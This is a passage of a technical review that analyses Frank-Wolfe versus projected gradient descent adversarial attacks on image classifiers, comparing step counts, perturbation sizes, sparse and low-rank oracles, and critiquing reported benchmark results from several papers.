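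On ImageNet, MI-FGSM needed 3.7 fewer steps than PGD, and Frank-Wolfe needed only 0.2 fewer than MI-FGSM. The corresponding differences on MNIST were 2.2 and 0.7 steps. Momentum thus appears to account for about 95% of the steps Frank-Wolfe saved over PGD on ImageNet and about three quarters of those it saved on MNIST.

Chen and colleagues do not report how much the step counts varied between images. With only 250 images, a difference of 0.2 steps could easily be due to chance. The difference on MNIST is larger and comes from 1,000 images, so it is more likely to be real.

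Even so, the MNIST saving may not require Frank-Wolfe. With γ = 0.5, a pixel value that keeps moving in the same direction moves by 0.15, then 0.075, then 0.0375. A sign-step attack would produce the same sequence if its step size started at 0.15 and halved each time. A long first step followed by shorter ones may suit this network better than PGD's constant steps of 0.1.

The comparison also lacks a Frank-Wolfe attack without momentum, since the smallest β in the grid search was 0.1. It therefore can't show whether momentum helps Frank-Wolfe as much as it seems to help the sign-step attack. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, December 2025) reported no significant gain from adding momentum to Frank-Wolfe, although its results are for ℓ1 attacks.

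In the 2018 version, Chen and colleagues plotted the loss for a single image at different values of λ, the factor that enlarges the oracle's ball. The loss fell faster with larger values. Since λ lengthens only the sign step, the longer steps produced the speed-up, at least for this image.

### How small can the perturbation be?

PGD solves a fixed-budget problem, in which any perturbation inside the ball is acceptable. It has no reason to prefer a small one, so the size it happens to return is a poor measure of how small a perturbation it could find. A fair test of perturbation size has to ask each attack for the smallest one it can find:

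$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to the classifier giving the target label for } x+\delta.$$

Minimum-norm attacks are designed to find the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. One example, the CW (Carlini-Wagner) attack, minimizes a weighted sum of perturbation size and a loss, and searches for a suitable weight. Another, FAB, which is part of AutoAttack, repeatedly linearizes the classifier and, like Frank-Wolfe, favours points closer to the original image.

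An attacker can also use a fixed-budget attack to solve the minimum-norm problem by searching for the smallest radius at which the attack still succeeds. Starting from a radius of 0.05, ten rounds of halving the search interval locate the smallest one to within about 0.00005.

In 2018, Chen and colleagues attacked 500 images on Inception V3 and on ResNet V2, and for each attack they searched for the setting that gave the smallest perturbation. Each attack could take up to 1,000 iterations. Both PGD and Frank-Wolfe succeeded on every image, except for one PGD failure in the ℓ2 test on ResNet V2.

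| Classifier and norm | PGD size | Frank-Wolfe size | PGD time | Frank-Wolfe time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3, ℓ∞ | 0.0027 | 0.0034 | 39.1 s | 13.7 s |
| ResNet V2, ℓ∞ | 0.0031 | 0.0031 | 26.8 s | 14.9 s |
| Inception V3, ℓ2 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 143.2 s | 50.6 s |
| ResNet V2, ℓ2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 168.2 s | 47.1 s |

PGD found smaller perturbations in three of the four tests and tied in the other. In the 2018 version, Chen and colleagues therefore emphasized Frank-Wolfe's speed and described its perturbation size on Inception V3 as moderate. They first claimed that Frank-Wolfe gives smaller perturbations in 2020, after they had stopped searching for the smallest radius.

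PGD's perturbation size of 0.0027 on Inception V3 is about a seventh of the 0.019 that Frank-Wolfe averaged on the same classifier in 2020. The images and target labels differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The ℓ∞ averages for PGD and Frank-Wolfe in the 2018 search are all below one brightness level, so an 8-bit image could not store most of these perturbations exactly.

The 2018 Frank-Wolfe attack had no momentum and used λ = 5 for ℓ∞ and λ = 20 for ℓ2, which made it behave more like PGD. These results show that PGD can find very small perturbations, but not how the 2020 version would do in the same search.

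The minimum-norm attacks did not always find the smallest perturbations. CW's ℓ2 perturbations were the smallest on Inception V3, averaging 0.57, but averaged 1.45 on ResNet V2. Its ℓ∞ perturbations were larger than PGD's on both classifiers, and on Inception V3 it took 745 seconds per image. Chen and colleagues point out that CW was originally an ℓ2 attack and needs special changes for ℓ∞.

Frank-Wolfe was between 1.8 and 3.6 times as fast as PGD in the 2018 tests, but the different step sizes again make the comparison hard to interpret. In the ℓ2 tests, Frank-Wolfe's settings gave gradient steps of 0.6ε, or about 0.5 at the radii where the search ended. PGD's listed step size was 0.05, so its steps were about a tenth as long if they had a fixed length.

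In the ℓ∞ tests, PGD's listed step was 0.01, more than three times the average size of its final perturbations. If Chen and colleagues kept that step while they shrank the radius, PGD would have been able to cross the whole ball in one step. Clipping would then have given

$$\delta_{t+1}=-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\qquad\text{whenever }\eta\ge 2\varepsilon,$$

for every pixel value with a nonzero gradient entry. This is also the Frank-Wolfe update with γ = 1 and no momentum. PGD would have jumped from corner to corner, unable to make small corrections, which could have cost it many extra iterations.

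### Comparisons with equal numbers of steps

Few independent tests give Frank-Wolfe and PGD the same number of steps. Korotkova and Katrutsa do, but apart from an FGSM baseline, their results cover only ℓ1 attacks.

*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, by Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, gives a closer comparison for ℓ∞. It presents one attack with two interchangeable update rules, PGD and Frank-Wolfe. Both versions use the same loss, which rewards the attack when a wrong label's probability exceeds the correct one's. In the early steps, the loss also includes a term that rewards any large change in the classifier's output probabilities, and this term gradually fades to zero. Neither version keeps a running average of gradients.

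Sriramanan and colleagues found that Frank-Wolfe gave the stronger attack with 10 steps and PGD with 100. They therefore recommend Frank-Wolfe for generating examples during adversarial training, where few steps are available, and PGD for evaluating defences. Although they tested mainly defended models, their results suggest that Frank-Wolfe can have an early advantage that does not come from momentum.

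The starting point may partly explain this pattern. Both versions start at a random corner of the ball, with every pixel value changed by +ε or −ε before clipping to the pixel range. If a value starts at the wrong limit, Frank-Wolfe's first step moves it by 2γε, twice as far as a PGD step with η = γε. Frank-Wolfe's later steps in that direction get shorter, so with a constant γ the value never reaches the opposite limit, whereas PGD reaches it in a finite number of steps. The two rules have separate step-size settings, so tuning could also explain some of the difference.

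This design cannot test the claim about perturbation size. Some pixel values will almost always start at the limit that their gradient pushes them toward and stay there, so both versions end with perturbations of about the maximum ℓ∞ size.

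## When does avoiding projection pay?

Skipping projection saves computation mainly for the ℓ1 ball and for balls of low-rank matrices, and the saving matters only if projection takes up a large share of each attack step.

On these sets, Frank-Wolfe may also have the advantage of producing simple perturbations. The oracle returns, for example, a single changed pixel value or a rank-one pattern, and an average of a few of these is still fairly simple. An attacker might therefore choose Frank-Wolfe even if it saves no time.

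### One pixel value per step

The ℓ1 oracle changes one pixel value per call. It minimizes a linear function over the ℓ1 ball of radius ε, which is a polytope with 2d corners, and a linear function over a polytope always has a minimum at a corner. Each corner changes a single value by ε, up or down, so K steps change at most K values, and fewer if the oracle picks the same value more than once.

Bomze and colleagues note that the oracle's computation grows only linearly with d, but skipping the sort that projection requires saves very little of the computation in an attack step.

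The pixel range causes a bigger problem. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 12, a corner of the ball moves one pixel value by twelve times the full brightness range. Even a step with γ = 0.1 would move it by 1.2 times that range, so clipping discards part of the budget. If the gradient entry for that value stays the largest, the oracle returns the same corner again, and the next step only shrinks the rest of the perturbation.

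### The ℓ1 oracle with pixel limits

An oracle that takes the pixel range into account avoids this waste. Let w = −g, the direction that lowers f. Each pixel value should move in the direction of sign(w_i), and the room it has depends on its original brightness:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} 1-x_i & \text{if } w_i>0,\\ x_i & \text{if } w_i<0.\end{cases}$$

Writing a_i for the distance that value i moves, the oracle has to solve

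$$\max_a \sum_i |w_i|\,a_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le a_i\le z_i,\qquad \sum_i a_i\le\varepsilon.$$

Each unit of budget used on value i lowers the linear approximation by |w_i|. The oracle therefore ranks the values by gradient magnitude, moves the first as far as it can go, then the second, and continues until the budget runs out. The last value may move only part of the way. No other allocation lowers the approximation more. If some budget went to a value with a smaller |w_i| while one with a larger |w_i| still had room to move, shifting a little budget to the second value would lower the approximation further.

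Suppose an image has the four values (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6), w is (5, −3, 2, −1) and ε is 1. The first value can rise by only 0.1 and the second can fall by 0.5. The third rises by the remaining 0.4, and the fourth stays the same. The predicted decrease is 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.8. The ordinary oracle would apply the whole change to the first value, and clipping would leave a predicted decrease of only 0.5.

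Croce and Hein give this solution as the steepest step for ℓ1 attacks. The inequality that defines the ranking in their proposition is reversed, so code that copied it literally would use the budget on the least useful pixel values first.

With this oracle, one call usually changes many pixel values. If brightness is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, each value has room to move 0.5 on average, so a budget of ε covers about 2ε values. Croce and Hein prove that the expected number is at least (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, which is 18.5 for ε = 12, and find numerically that it is above 2ε for reasonable ε. Ten calls at ε = 12 could therefore change about 250 values. A call changes only one value when that value has room for the whole budget.

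When an ℓ1 attack also enforces the valid pixel range, each Frank-Wolfe step must rank the values, which takes O(d log d) time for an input of dimension d. Exact projection onto the same constraint set takes time of the same order, so Frank-Wolfe loses most of its computational advantage.

### Projection can also produce sparse attacks

Croce and Hein used this oracle to motivate ℓ1-APGD, an ℓ1 version of the self-adjusting PGD in AutoAttack, rather than to build a Frank-Wolfe attack. A step that changes only about 2ε of 3,072 values makes slow progress when the attack has few iterations, so ℓ1-APGD starts with much denser steps and gradually makes them sparser.

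Each step selects the t values with the largest gradient entries and moves each by η/t. The attack then projects onto the ball and the pixel range together. At first, t is a fifth of all values and η equals ε, so on CIFAR-10 with ε = 12, the attack moves 614 values by about 5 brightness levels each. After every 4% of the iterations, the attack resets t to two thirds of the number of values changed in the best perturbation so far. If t has almost stopped falling, the attack divides η by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise, it restores η to ε and restarts from the best point.

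Projection helps make these perturbations sparse. Its threshold sets small changes to zero, so a pixel value that the attack changed by mistake can return exactly to its original brightness. An ordinary Frank-Wolfe step with γ below 1 would only shrink the change.

The full version of ℓ1-APGD spends 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3ε, 30% at 2ε and the rest at ε. Croce and Hein tested it on twelve CIFAR-10 models with a limit of 100 iterations, and it gave the lowest robust accuracy on eleven. On one model trained to resist ℓ2 perturbations, it reduced robust accuracy to 27.1%, compared with 32.3% for SLIDE, an earlier ℓ1 version of PGD that selects a fixed fraction of the values in each step. None of the competing attacks used Frank-Wolfe, so these results don't show how well the oracle with pixel limits would do.

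More recent experiments suggest that ℓ1 attacks may not need large changes to individual values. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limited how far each value could move while keeping the total ℓ1 budget fixed. They tested ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and a minimum-norm attack on normally trained models, in 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset. With limits no higher than 32/255, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success rate.

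For ℓ1-APGD on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a total budget of 4, limiting the change to each value to 16/255 reduced the success rate from 96.0% to 92.7%. Under this limit, the attack must change at least 64 values to use the whole budget. In two other settings, the success rate rose under the limit, even though the limit only removes perturbations from the allowed set. Shirian and colleagues attribute such increases to the optimizer, which means the attack without the limit had missed perturbations it was allowed to use. Results were more varied for adversarially trained models.

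These attacks enforced the limit by projecting after every step. Clipping the perturbation only once the attack had finished lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points more than projecting did, because the attack could no longer use the lost budget elsewhere. A Frank-Wolfe attack could enforce the same limit c without projection by replacing z_i in the oracle with the smaller of z_i and c.

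### Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2

Projection is more awkward for norms such as ℓ1.5. AutoPGD has no version for these norms, so Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) used Auto-Frank-Wolfe in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. Boreiko and colleagues had introduced that attack to generate images that help explain a classifier's decisions.

For p above 1, the oracle again maximizes the sum of |w_i|a_i, but now the sum of a_i^p can be at most ε^p. Adding a multiplier μ for this constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives |w_i| = μp·a_i^{p−1} for every value that has not reached its pixel limit. The solution is therefore

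$$a_i=\min\left\{z_i,\ \left(\frac{|w_i|}{p\mu}\right)^{1/(p-1)}\right\}.$$

If the pixel limits alone keep the perturbation inside the ball, the oracle sets every value to its limit. Otherwise, it must find the μ that puts the perturbation on the ball's boundary, which takes O(d log d) time.

To project a vector u onto the same set, an algorithm also has to find a multiplier, but each entry must then satisfy

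$$a_i+\mu p\,a_i^{p-1}=|u_i|.$$

For most values of p this equation has no simple closed-form solution, so projection requires solving it numerically for every pixel value and every trial μ. This would probably still take less computation than the gradient, so avoiding projection mainly makes the code simpler.

p also controls sparsity through the exponent 1/(p−1). At p = 1.5 the exponent is 2, so a gradient entry ten times as large as another produces a change a hundred times as large, before pixel limits apply. At p = 1.01 the exponent is 100, and nearly the whole budget goes to a few pixel values. Duhme and colleagues used p = 1.01 to approximate ℓ1 because values of p closer to 1 were numerically unstable.

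One experiment compared ℓp norms with p from 1 to 2 on nine network architectures and four datasets, choosing each radius to cut accuracy to a third of its normal level. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance between sparse and smooth perturbations. This is a reason to use these norms, and Frank-Wolfe makes them easier to use, but the experiment did not test whether Frank-Wolfe produces stronger attacks than projection.

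### Removing old corners

When the best perturbation lies on a face of a polytope, ordinary Frank-Wolfe tends to zigzag between the corners of that face. Poorly chosen early corners also keep some weight in the average that forms the perturbation. Away-step and pairwise Frank-Wolfe fix this by tracking an active set, which contains every corner with positive weight in the current average.

Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi (2015), in *On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants*, describe both methods. At each step, the oracle finds the best corner s of the whole set. The algorithm also finds the worst corner v in the active set, meaning the one with the largest inner product with the gradient. The away-step method then compares two directions:

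$$\text{Frank-Wolfe: } s-\delta,\qquad \text{away: } \delta-v.$$

Away-step Frank-Wolfe moves either toward a vertex of the constraint set or away from a vertex v in the active set, choosing the direction with the larger predicted decrease in the objective. An away step of size γ changes the weight of v from α to (1 + γ)α − γ and multiplies all other weights by 1 + γ. The largest allowed step, α/(1 − α), reduces the weight of v to zero and removes it from the active set.

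The pairwise method adds the two directions, which gives s − v. It moves weight directly from the worst active corner to the best corner and leaves the other corners' weights unchanged. In the following example, C is the worst active corner and D is the new corner returned by the oracle.

| Corner | Before | Ordinary step, γ = 0.2 | Away step, γ = 0.25 | Pairwise step, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
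| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

In an ℓ1 attack, removing a corner usually returns its pixel value to the original brightness.

For strongly convex functions over a polytope, Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi prove that both methods converge linearly (the error shrinks geometrically). They prove a weaker guarantee for the pairwise method, but that method often does better in practice when the solution is sparse. A neural network's loss is not convex, so these rates do not apply to attacks.

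Without assuming convexity, Bomze and colleagues give a local result for the away-step method on the simplex, the set of all possible weightings of a list of corners. Once the method is close enough to a stationary point on the boundary, it drops one unneeded corner per step, provided its away steps are long enough. An attack that stops after a few steps may never get that close.

These methods are hard to run efficiently on a GPU, which is fastest when it performs the same operation on many images at once. Active sets differ in size between images, and one image may need an away step while another needs an ordinary one. The standard versions also search for the best step size at every iteration. *Linearly Convergent Frank-Wolfe with Backtracking Line-Search* (Pedregosa, Négiar and colleagues, 2018) replaces this search with a simpler check that the loss has fallen far enough, but different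 images could still need different numbers of checks.

The ℓ1 ball should make batching easier than this suggests. Each corner corresponds to one pixel value, so the algorithm can read the weights from the perturbation. The weight of an active corner is |δ_i|/ε, and any remaining weight belongs to the original image, which the algorithm can treat as one more point in the active set. Finding the worst corner then takes one pass over the changed pixel values, which a GPU can do for a whole batch.

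### An ℓ1 comparison with PGD

Korotkova and Katrutsa compared ordinary, momentum and away-step Frank-Wolfe with PGD in the ℓ1 ball. They also discuss the pairwise method and show one example attack, but they leave the method out of their result tables. The table below gives their results for 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a ResNet-56 with 94.37% accuracy when not under attack.

| Attack | Accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Accuracy, ε = 64/255 | Time per image | Values changed |
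|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (ℓ∞ ball) | 50.72% | 20.90% | 154 ms | 3,072 |
| PGD, 1 step | 94.25% | 94.26% | 162 ms | 2,937 |
| Frank-Wolfe, 1 step | 94.00% | 92.88% | 1.3 ms | 1.0 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 94.24% | 94.19% | 1,305 ms | 2,957 |
| Frank-Wolfe, 10 steps | 94.00% | 92.08% | 12.8 ms | 2.8 |
| Frank-Wolfe with momentum, 10 steps | 94.00% | 92.13% | 12.8 ms | 2.0 |
| Away-step, 10 steps | 94.00% | 92.10% | 3,895 ms | 2.8 |

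At the larger radius, ten Frank-Wolfe steps caused 229 additional errors, compared with 18 for ten PGD steps. Momentum and away steps made almost no difference. Korotkova and Katrutsa conclude that ordinary Frank-Wolfe gives the strongest ℓ1 attacks and takes less time than PGD.

However, the radii are very small. An ℓ1 radius of 64/255 is about 0.25, compared with the usual 12. It lets the attacker change one pixel value by a quarter of the brightness range, or spread the same total change over several. The ℓ1 attacks therefore leave accuracy almost unchanged, and the results are weak evidence about attacks at the usual radius, where the pixel range matters much more. FGSM lowers accuracy far more because it uses the ℓ∞ ball. With the same ε, it can change all 3,072 values by 64 levels each, for a total change 3,072 times as large.

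The PGD baseline also seems weak. It changed nearly every pixel value, and the classifier's accuracy under attack hardly depended on the radius. Korotkova and Katrutsa do not specify PGD's step rule. If it used ordinary sign steps, each step would move all values by the same amount and projection would shrink them equally, so with a budget of 64 brightness levels, each value would move by only about 0.02 levels. Very short gradient steps that never reached the edge of the ball could also explain the results. In either case, a sparse version of PGD such as SLIDE or ℓ1-APGD would have been a fairer comparison.

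The running times are just as hard to explain. One FGSM step took about 120 times as long as one Frank-Wolfe step, although each needs one gradient and neither projects. The difference must come from something other than projection, perhaps different code or batch sizes. One PGD step took only 8 ms longer than one FGSM step, so projection could account for at most about 5% of the PGD step's time. Korotkova and Katrutsa timed the away-step method on one image at a time because it is difficult to batch, so its times are not comparable with those of ordinary Frank-Wolfe.

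The large difference in speed disappears on a Vision Transformer (ViT), a much larger network. Ten PGD steps took 4.04 seconds, and ten Frank-Wolfe steps with momentum took 3.89 seconds. One FGSM step took 0.51 seconds, and one Frank-Wolfe step took 0.38 seconds.

The ten-step row of the ViT accuracy results probably contains a copying error. At the largest radius, five Frank-Wolfe steps reduced accuracy only from 97.28% to 97.21%, but the entry for ten steps is 92.08%. All four accuracies in the ten-step row, and its average of 2.78 changed values, are identical to the ResNet-56 results. Korotkova and Katrutsa cite this row as evidence that ordinary Frank-Wolfe gives the strongest attack on the ViT. Without it, the best evidence is the five-step result, which is only 7 additional errors in 10,000 images.

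The effect is larger for their third model, a logistic regression on MNIST. One Frank-Wolfe step with ε = 0.5 lowered accuracy from 92.68% to 87.22%, while PGD lowered it to 92.64%. Two more Frank-Wolfe steps lowered accuracy by only another 0.01 percentage points. None of the three models was trained to be robust.

### SAIF: a mask and a perturbation

An attacker may want to change few pixel values and also keep each change small. Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, split the attack into two parts. A perturbation p says how much each value would change, and a mask s says how much of that change to apply. The classifier receives x + s⊙p, where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the constraints are

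$$\|p\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\qquad s\in[0,1]^d,\qquad \|s\|_1\le k.$$

If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, the chain rule gives s⊙g as the gradient for p and p⊙g as the gradient for s. The oracle for p is the usual ℓ∞ one. The oracle for s assigns 1 to at most k entries, those where p⊙g is most negative, and 0 to the rest. This is the ranking rule from the ℓ1 oracle with pixel limits, except that every entry has a room of 1. The attack should not start with p and s both at zero, because then both gradients are zero and it cannot move.

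SAIF updates both parts at once with the same step size,

$$\eta_t=\frac{1}{2^{r_t}\sqrt{t+1}},$$

raising r_t until the step improves the loss. Imtiaz and colleagues say that it usually converges in about 20 iterations.

The tests used 5,000 images and two normally trained ImageNet classifiers. The table shows some of the results for Inception V3, with ε in brightness levels.

| Goal | ε | k | SAIF success | Best competing result |
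|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen label | 255 | 100 | 55.97% | 0.40% |
| Chosen label | 255 | 600 | 100% | 90.97% |
| Chosen label | 10 | 3,000 | 90.29% | 58.27% |
| Any wrong label | 10 | 1,000 | 89.02% | 40.52% |
| Any wrong label | 100 | 10 | 0% | 4.67% |

A k of 1,000 is 0.37% of the values in an image. SAIF had the higher success rate in most settings, often by a wide margin, but it failed completely in the last one shown. On CIFAR-10, with k = 1 and no effective limit on the size of the change, SAIF's reported success rate was 91.20%, compared with 10.78% for the SparseFool attack.

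The constraint on s does not guarantee that at most k values change. Each oracle answer has at most k nonzero entries, but the average of T different answers can have up to kT. SAIF's pseudocode has no step that trims the final mask to k entries, although Imtiaz and colleagues report success rates for at most k changed values. If they did not trim the masks, the comparison with other sparse attacks would be unfair.

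Another of their results points the same way. They measure how well the changed pixels overlap with a box around the main object in each image, dividing the number of changed pixels inside the box by the number of pixels that are in the box or changed. With 200 changed pixels, the limit in the results table, the score cannot exceed 200 divided by the number of pixels in the box, so SAIF's average score of 0.126 would need boxes of around 1,600 pixels, less than 2% of a 299 × 299 image. The main text gives a limit of 2,000 for the same test, which would allow boxes of up to 18% of the image. The discrepancy could come from the settings, but masks with more than k nonzero entries would also explain it.

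SAIF took 15 seconds per image, while the Homotopy attack, which came closest to it in most of the targeted tests on Inception V3, took 1,500 seconds. A PGD attack with limits on both the number and size of the changes took 1.46 seconds, but its success rate in the fourth setting in the table was only 11.21%. Because this PGD attack also lacks SAIF's split into mask and perturbation, comparing the two can't isolate what Frank-Wolfe contributes. Imtiaz and colleagues also tested SAIF without the sparsity constraint and with another loss, but not with projection in place of the Frank-Wolfe steps. This test would be easy to run, since projecting the mask would take about as much computation as an ℓ1 projection with pixel limits.

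### Low-rank perturbations

The case for avoiding projection is strongest when the perturbation is a matrix with a limited nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2021) use this threat set in *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* to find perturbations that look like blurring. The corner-like points of this set are rank-one matrices, each the product of a column vector and a row vector.

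For a gradient matrix M, the smallest possible inner product over the ball is −ε times the largest singular value of M. The oracle reaches it with

$$V=-\varepsilon\,u_1v_1^{\mathsf T},$$

where u_1 and v_1 are the singular vectors that belong to that value. After K steps from the original image, the perturbation has rank at most K. Projection instead decomposes the whole matrix, subtracts a threshold from all its singular values as in the ℓ1 case, and puts the matrix back together.

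Kazemi and colleagues emphasize this difference but report no running times. By a rough count, a full decomposition of an n × n matrix takes about 20n³ operations, or 670 million for the three colour channels of a 224 × 224 image. Finding only the leading pair by 20 rounds of repeated multiplication takes about 12 million. But a forward and backward pass through ResNet-50 takes about 24 billion, so the full decomposition adds only about 3%. Its share of the running time may be larger, because GPUs handle such decompositions less efficiently than convolutions. On a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image, both methods require negligible computation.

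The decomposition takes a larger share of the computation as images grow, because its work scales with n³, where n is the image width, while a convolutional network's scales with n². By this count, the two would require equal work at a width of about 8,000 pixels.

Kazemi and colleagues ignore the pixel range during the attack and clip only the final image. Clipping can never take a perturbation outside an ℓp ball, but it can take one outside a nuclear-norm ball. For example, a 2 × 2 perturbation of all ones has a nuclear norm of 2. If one of those pixels is already white, clipping removes its change and the norm rises to about 2.24.

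The Frank-Wolfe attack did well against adversarially trained models. The results are for a robust CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 81.25% clean accuracy, and each attack ran for 20 steps.

| Attack | Accuracy | Average ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 49.95% | 1.68 |
| Nuclear-norm, radius 1 | 44.28% | 1.38 |
| Nuclear-norm, radius 3 | 3.06% | 3.37 |

The attack with radius 3 was much more successful than PGD, which is not surprising because its perturbations were twice as long. The result for radius 1 is more interesting because the perturbations were shorter than PGD's and still caused more errors. On a robust ImageNet model, the nuclear-norm attack with radius 1 reduced accuracy to 38.3% with an average perturbation length of 1.45. PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 reduced it to 42.07% with a length of 2.97.

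These comparisons don't show that Frank-Wolfe is a better solver. PGD was limited to an ℓ∞ ball and wasn't set up to keep the ℓ2 length of its perturbations small, and the robust models had been trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. PGD with an ℓ2 limit, or with projection onto the same nuclear-norm ball, would have been a better test. The nuclear-norm attack was also less effective than PGD against some defences. One of them, ME-Net, hides random pixels and reconstructs the image as a low-rank matrix. On a ResNet-50 with this defence, accuracy was 9.14% under PGD, compared with 47.66% under the nuclear-norm attack with radius 1 and 17.81% with radius 3.

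The nuclear-norm radius probably applies to each colour channel separately. A matrix cannot have a nuclear norm smaller than its ℓ2 length, yet the average nuclear norm for radius 1 was 0.91, below the average ℓ2 length of 1.38. The numbers are consistent if 0.91 is the average for one channel and 1.38 is the length of all three together. This would also explain a result for randomized smoothing, a defence with a provable minimum accuracy within a given ℓ2 radius. At radius 0.25, the provable accuracy was 52.26%, but the attack with a nuclear-norm radius of 0.25 lowered accuracy to 48.66%. With a separate budget for each channel, the total ℓ2 length could reach 0.43, which is beyond the range the proof covers.

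Kazemi and colleagues also divide the image into regions and add up the regions' nuclear norms, which lets an attacker confine the blurring to part of the picture. The oracle then puts the entire budget into one region. Their formula selects the region whose gradient has the largest nuclear norm, but it should select the one whose gradient has the largest leading singular value. If the gradients in two regions have singular values (3, 0) and (2, 2), their formula selects the second, although a rank-one change lowers the linear approximation by 3ε in the first region and only 2ε in the second.

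## Does it find errors on robust models that PGD misses?

To fool a model on an image where PGD fails, Frank-Wolfe must try a perturbation that PGD doesn't. With the same loss and threat set, the two attacks have the same stationary points, so they can differ only in which of these points they approach, which perturbations they try on the way, and how quickly they get there.

### The same stationary points

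Exact-gradient PGD stops moving when the projection sends a step straight back to where it began:

$$\delta = P_S\big(\delta-\eta\nabla f\big).$$

For a convex set S, δ is the nearest allowed point to some outside point u exactly when ⟨u − δ, v − δ⟩ ≤ 0 for every v in S. If some v made this product positive, a short move from δ toward v would bring δ closer to u. Putting u = δ − η∇f into the condition and dividing by −η gives

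$$\langle\nabla f,\,v-\delta\rangle\ge 0\quad\text{for every } v\in S,$$

which is the condition for a Frank-Wolfe gap of zero. The argument also works in reverse, and the step size η drops out.

Sign-step PGD has the same stationary points as Frank-Wolfe in the ℓ∞ ball. A clipped sign step leaves a pixel value unchanged only if its gradient entry is zero or the value is already at the limit that lowers f most. A pixel value contributes nothing to the Frank-Wolfe gap only in the same two cases. Restricting pixels to their valid range makes S smaller but keeps it convex.

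However, the attacks do not necessarily settle at these points. PGD with a fixed step can keep jumping back and forth across a minimum inside the ball. Frank-Wolfe can even leave a stationary point, because it usually shrinks the perturbation of a pixel value whose gradient entry is zero. An attack succeeds as soon as the label changes, so the points it visits along the way matter as much as the one it is moving toward.

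### How the paths come apart

Suppose an attack may change a pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels and starts at −8. The gradient favours an increase below −6, a decrease between −6 and −3, and an increase again above −3. PGD with a step of 3.2 moves from −8 to −4.8, where the gradient sends it back to −8, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Frank-Wolfe with γ = 0.4 has the same nominal sign step, γε = 3.2, but it moves 40% of the way from −8 to +8. This takes it past −3 to −1.6, then to 2.24 and on toward +8.

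Frank-Wolfe finds an error that PGD misses if the classifier errs only above +5, but the reverse is true if it errs only between −5 and −4, where PGD lands in one step and Frank-Wolfe jumps past. A PGD step of 6.4 would also have landed on −1.6, and a PGD run starting from 0 would have reached +8 without meeting the hump. So an apparent advantage of Frank-Wolfe may come from the step size or the starting point.

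Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked robust models from RobustBench and found that fixed-step PGD often returns to a perturbation it has already tried. Without momentum, each step depends only on the current perturbation, so the attack then repeats the same loop. Stopping when a perturbation repeats saved up to 96% of the iterations, depending on the model, without changing the measured robust accuracy.

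In one loop of length two on a CIFAR-10 model, the cosine similarity between successive sign vectors settled near 0.7. Two sign vectors that disagree in n of d entries have a cosine similarity of 1 − 2n/d, so about 15% of the pixel values were changing direction at every step. PGD moves each of these values back and forth between two levels at most one step apart. Given the same alternating signs, Frank-Wolfe with the schedule 2/(k+2) would average them out, leaving each value only about 0.05ε from its original brightness after 20 steps, so the two attacks would try quite different images.

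When PGD gets stuck in a loop, Frank-Wolfe won't necessarily find an image that fools the model. Doldo and colleagues explain that a loop often forms because the nearest adversarial example lies outside the ball, so the gradient keeps pointing past the boundary. In such cases, there is no error inside the ball for PGD to miss. They also found that AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, often does no better than PGD with a fixed step and sometimes does worse, although its inventors credited part of its strength to avoiding cycles. Frank-Wolfe's shrinking steps should also avoid most loops, but on this evidence that is a weak reason to expect it to find more errors.

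The number of steps is probably more important. When PGD can fool a robust model on an image at all, it often needs fewer than ten iterations, but Doldo and colleagues found images that took thousands. A ten-step comparison therefore mostly tests speed on moderately difficult images, unlike a thousand-step comparison.

Frank-Wolfe is slow to correct early mistakes. If the oracle pushes a pixel value the wrong way for the first five steps and the right way afterwards, the schedule 2/(k+2) takes 77 steps in total to bring that value within 1% of the correct limit. PGD with a step of ε/4 moves a value exactly from one limit to the other in eight steps. This may partly explain why Sriramanan and colleagues found Frank-Wolfe stronger with 10 steps and PGD stronger with 100.

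### What the distortion ratio measures

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2021) provide some indirect evidence about how far the paths differ on robust models in *Understanding Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*. They ran 20-step ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 test images, using normally trained and adversarially trained versions of three network architectures. They measured the distortion ratio, ‖δ‖₂/(ε√d), which equals 1 only if every pixel value has moved by the full ε.

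On all three architectures, the ratio was close to its maximum for the robust networks and lower for the standard ones. Perturbations for both kinds of network had near-maximal ℓ∞ size, but a single pixel value can be enough to produce that, while the ratio depends on all 3,072 values.

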